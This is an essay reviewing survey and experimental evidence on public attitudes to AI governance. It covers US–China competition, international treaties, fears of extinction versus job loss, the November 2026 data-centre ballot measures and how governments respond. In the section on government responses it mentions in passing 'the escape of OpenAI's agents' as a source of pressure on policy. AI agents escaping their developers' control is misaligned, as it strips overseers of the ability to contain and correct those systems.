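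Answers about the importance of US leadership in AI vary with the question. In a survey of 2,000 adults for RAND in March and April 2025, 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China extremely or very important. Someone who gives a 6 out of 10 might well call the same aim only "somewhat important", so the two results may be closer than they look. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22% thought US leadership was not too important or not at all important.

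Mentioning China changes some people's minds about AI policy. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China taking the lead. The share who wanted the US to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, though 50% still preferred limits.

In spring 2026, Fathom, a philanthropically funded non-profit, asked Americans about international coordination on artificial general intelligence. Its report *AI Governance* reports that support fell sharply once the question made clear that the US would give up some control. Losing control is the drawback that matters most for a treaty, and any treaty with inspectors and limits on computing power would have it. But a fair description of such a treaty would also mention the control that China would give up, since that is what the US would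 get in return.

### A treaty or an international body

The clearest result on a treaty concerns weapons. The University of Maryland's CISSM (2025) found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. A person can support such a ban because it seems wrong for a machine to decide who dies, so we can't infer from this result whether the same people would support a treaty on superintelligence.

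Americans also seem open to international bodies, though not strongly attached to them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the top choices for who should decide how advanced AI develops. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) used the RAND survey to ask whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose one of the options, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

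Trust in the UN has been weaker. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a 2018 survey in which Americans trusted the UN with AI about as much as they trusted their own federal and state governments, and less than university researchers or the US military.

The best international evidence comes from conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Because of this randomization, if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must be the reason.

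*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology companies, and apply nationally or internationally. People chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, but international proposals only about 3 points more often than national ones. By these figures, a national safety rule would be clearly more popular than an international rule to promote innovation.

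People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to reflect a country's competitive position. The result is awkward for supporters of a treaty on superintelligence, who most need the US and China to take part.

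*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a study by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, is closer to a test of treaty terms. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the US, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Their proposals varied in four ways:

- 40, 80, 120 or 160 countries took part.
- The UN, the US, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together led the drafting.
- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
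- The agreement covered user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risk in general.

People in the experiment preferred wide participation, UN leadership and some form of enforcement. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the US and China, but these results suggest the public might accept it more readily if the UN led it. None of the proposals tested required people to give anything up, and none was specifically about extinction or loss of control, so we can't tell how much people would sacrifice to prevent either.

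Another obstacle is distrust between the two leading powers. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed Americans and Chinese people and found that both groups trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least. Scher and colleagues rely on verification for this reason. A voter who doesn't trust China could still support a treaty if its inspections seemed likely to catch cheating, so polls about trust may understate how acceptable such a treaty is.

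### Which fear is behind the support?

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who saw AI mainly as a risk with people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Those who saw it as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation, but the two groups differed less on whether rules should be national or international. International rules appealed more to people who already thought their country should work with others on global problems, even if it had to give up some sovereignty.

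This suggests that frightened people look to whoever can keep them safe. It also fits the finding that support for international rules was strongest for proposals covering AI in warfare, where the danger obviously crosses borders. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risk to society in general, so some people who saw AI as a risk may have been thinking of extinction and others of their jobs.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did include extinction in its measure of perceived risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,099 American adults rated on a seven-point scale whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally, people in the US, or future generations. The researchers averaged the four answers into one score. After adjustment for demographics and trust, people who scored one point higher on perceived risk showed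 about 0.6 points more support for bans and 0.5 points more support for slowing AI down.

Two of the three proposed bans were explicitly global. One covered data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and its average rating was 4.64, a little above the midpoint of 4. So perceived risk goes together with support for a kind of international rule. But the risk score combines extinction with three other harms, and extinction was the one people agreed with least, so the result could look much the same even if fear of extinction had no effect.

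Separating the four answers would only partly help, because people who fear one harm from AI tend to fear others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found, for example, that people who feared AI could become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation.

The invented example below shows why this is a problem. It groups 100 people by what they fear and counts how many support international rules.

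| What they fear | People | Supporters of international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and job loss | 40 | 32 |
| Job loss only | 20 | 16 |
| Extinction only | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 30 | 9 |

Of the 50 people who fear extinction, 35 (70%) support international rules, compared with 25 (50%) of the 50 who don't. This 20-point gap arises entirely because people who fear extinction are more likely to fear job loss too. Among people who fear job loss, 80% support the rules whether or not they also fear extinction, and among people who don't fear job loss, 30% do either way.

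Researchers can tell whether fear of extinction itself leads people to support international rules only by studying people who fear extinction but not nearer-term harms, or the reverse, and there may be few of them. Some other attitude could also cause both the fears and the support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those leaders may expect the worst from their products and want strict rules. People who already want strict rules might also call extinction likely because it helps their case.

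The RAND survey has similar limits, but it suggests that people's worries affect which institutions they trust. The odds that people would trust a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" rose by about 23% for each extra point, out of ten, that they gave to the importance of monitoring advanced AI. People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private companies, so someone with both worries could be drawn to different institutions.

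Only an experiment could settle which fear leads people to support international rules. Researchers would show randomly chosen groups a warning about extinction, job loss or misinformation, and then ask everyone to choose between treaties with different members, costs and inspections. No published study seems to have done this. When respondents in the study by Gallego and colleagues ranked seven AI risks, including existential risk, the most common top concerns were autonomous weapons and job displacement. Yet in the study's experiment, they preferred agreements that protected personal data. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may think international rules would work better for data. If so, the danger people fear most won't necessarily be the one they want a treaty to address.

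### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

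Some voters may have had wider worries about AI, but opposition to local data centres existed well before September's warnings. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and only 21% supported one. In June, 57% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they would ban a local data centre built without AI-specific rules, but it is unclear whether they objected to the data centre itself or to the lack of rules.

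The logic of collective action helps explain why people voted out of concern about water rather than extinction. A town that refuses a data centre protects its water and avoids the noise, whatever other towns do. But it can't noticeably reduce the risk of extinction, because the company can build somewhere else. The measures might raise costs for AI companies and delay some projects, but a company that moves its computers to another state or country is no easier to control.

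It is harder to tell whether AI affected the choice between candidates. Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could steer the elections, but wrote four days before the vote and could only speculate. AI was not among voters' top three issues in Gallup's October report. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either party would handle it better, according to Fortune. So even a voter who cared most about AI might not have known whom to vote for.

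### Do governments respond?

Public opinion has influenced American policy on trade, international conflicts and climate change, and Zhang and Dafoe expected its influence on AI policy to grow too. Some American politicians have called for action since the September warnings. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen says the country must "pump the brakes" until it has rules, and asks for mandatory safeguards and testing, which would be national measures.

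The White House accord, which companies signed at the end of that month, also partly matches what people wanted, since it provides for outside auditors. But it is voluntary, while 86% of Americans wanted independent standards to be mandatory. The escape of OpenAI's agents and the companies' own warnings also put pressure on the government, so the timing doesn't show that it was responding to voters.

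Public opinion can't explain which countries signed the September Call, though the leaders behind it may have had voters in mind. Support for slowing AI was similar in all six countries Politico polled, but Canada and Germany signed while the US, Britain and France did not.

The governments of the two leading powers also differ from their publics, in opposite directions. The US government rejects international control of AI, but Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment were about equally willing to accept national and international rules. China's government calls for rules through the UN, but its citizens preferred national ones.

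Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by arguing that when the public doesn't consider an issue important, institutions and influential people mostly decide what happens. They expect the technology lobby to win unless many more people mobilise. But public inattention also gives leaders some freedom to act. A president who wanted a treaty with China might face little opposition from voters who were thinking about prices. Senate approval would be harder to get, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, and so usually support from both parties. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

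### Do nearer-term harms lead to rules on extreme risks?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with everyday harms and working up to rules on catastrophic ones. Fathom's survey gives this strategy some support, since it found that Americans' top priorities for AI were child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards. Inspectors hired to check chatbots for child safety could later test models for more dangerous abilities, and the EU's AI Act expanded in roughly this way.

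The opposing view is that each harm leads to its own remedy. Opposition to data centres has produced limits on construction. Fear of unemployment could lead to retraining or to public funds that share the profits from AI. Every such policy that Fathom tested had majority support. None of these measures would stop a company from training a dangerous model. A fund that paid every citizen a share of AI profits might even make voters less willing to slow the industry down.

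Each view is probably right about some rules. Testing, audits and incident reports are useful against many harms, so people who want them for different reasons can support the same law. Compensation and local building restrictions do much less to reduce extreme risks. Testing, audits and incident reports could also prepare governments for an international agreement, since they can't verify each other's promises about frontier AI until they can inspect their own companies. But a country can protect children from chatbots without other countries' consent, so parents who have won such a law have no particular reason to demand a treaty with China.
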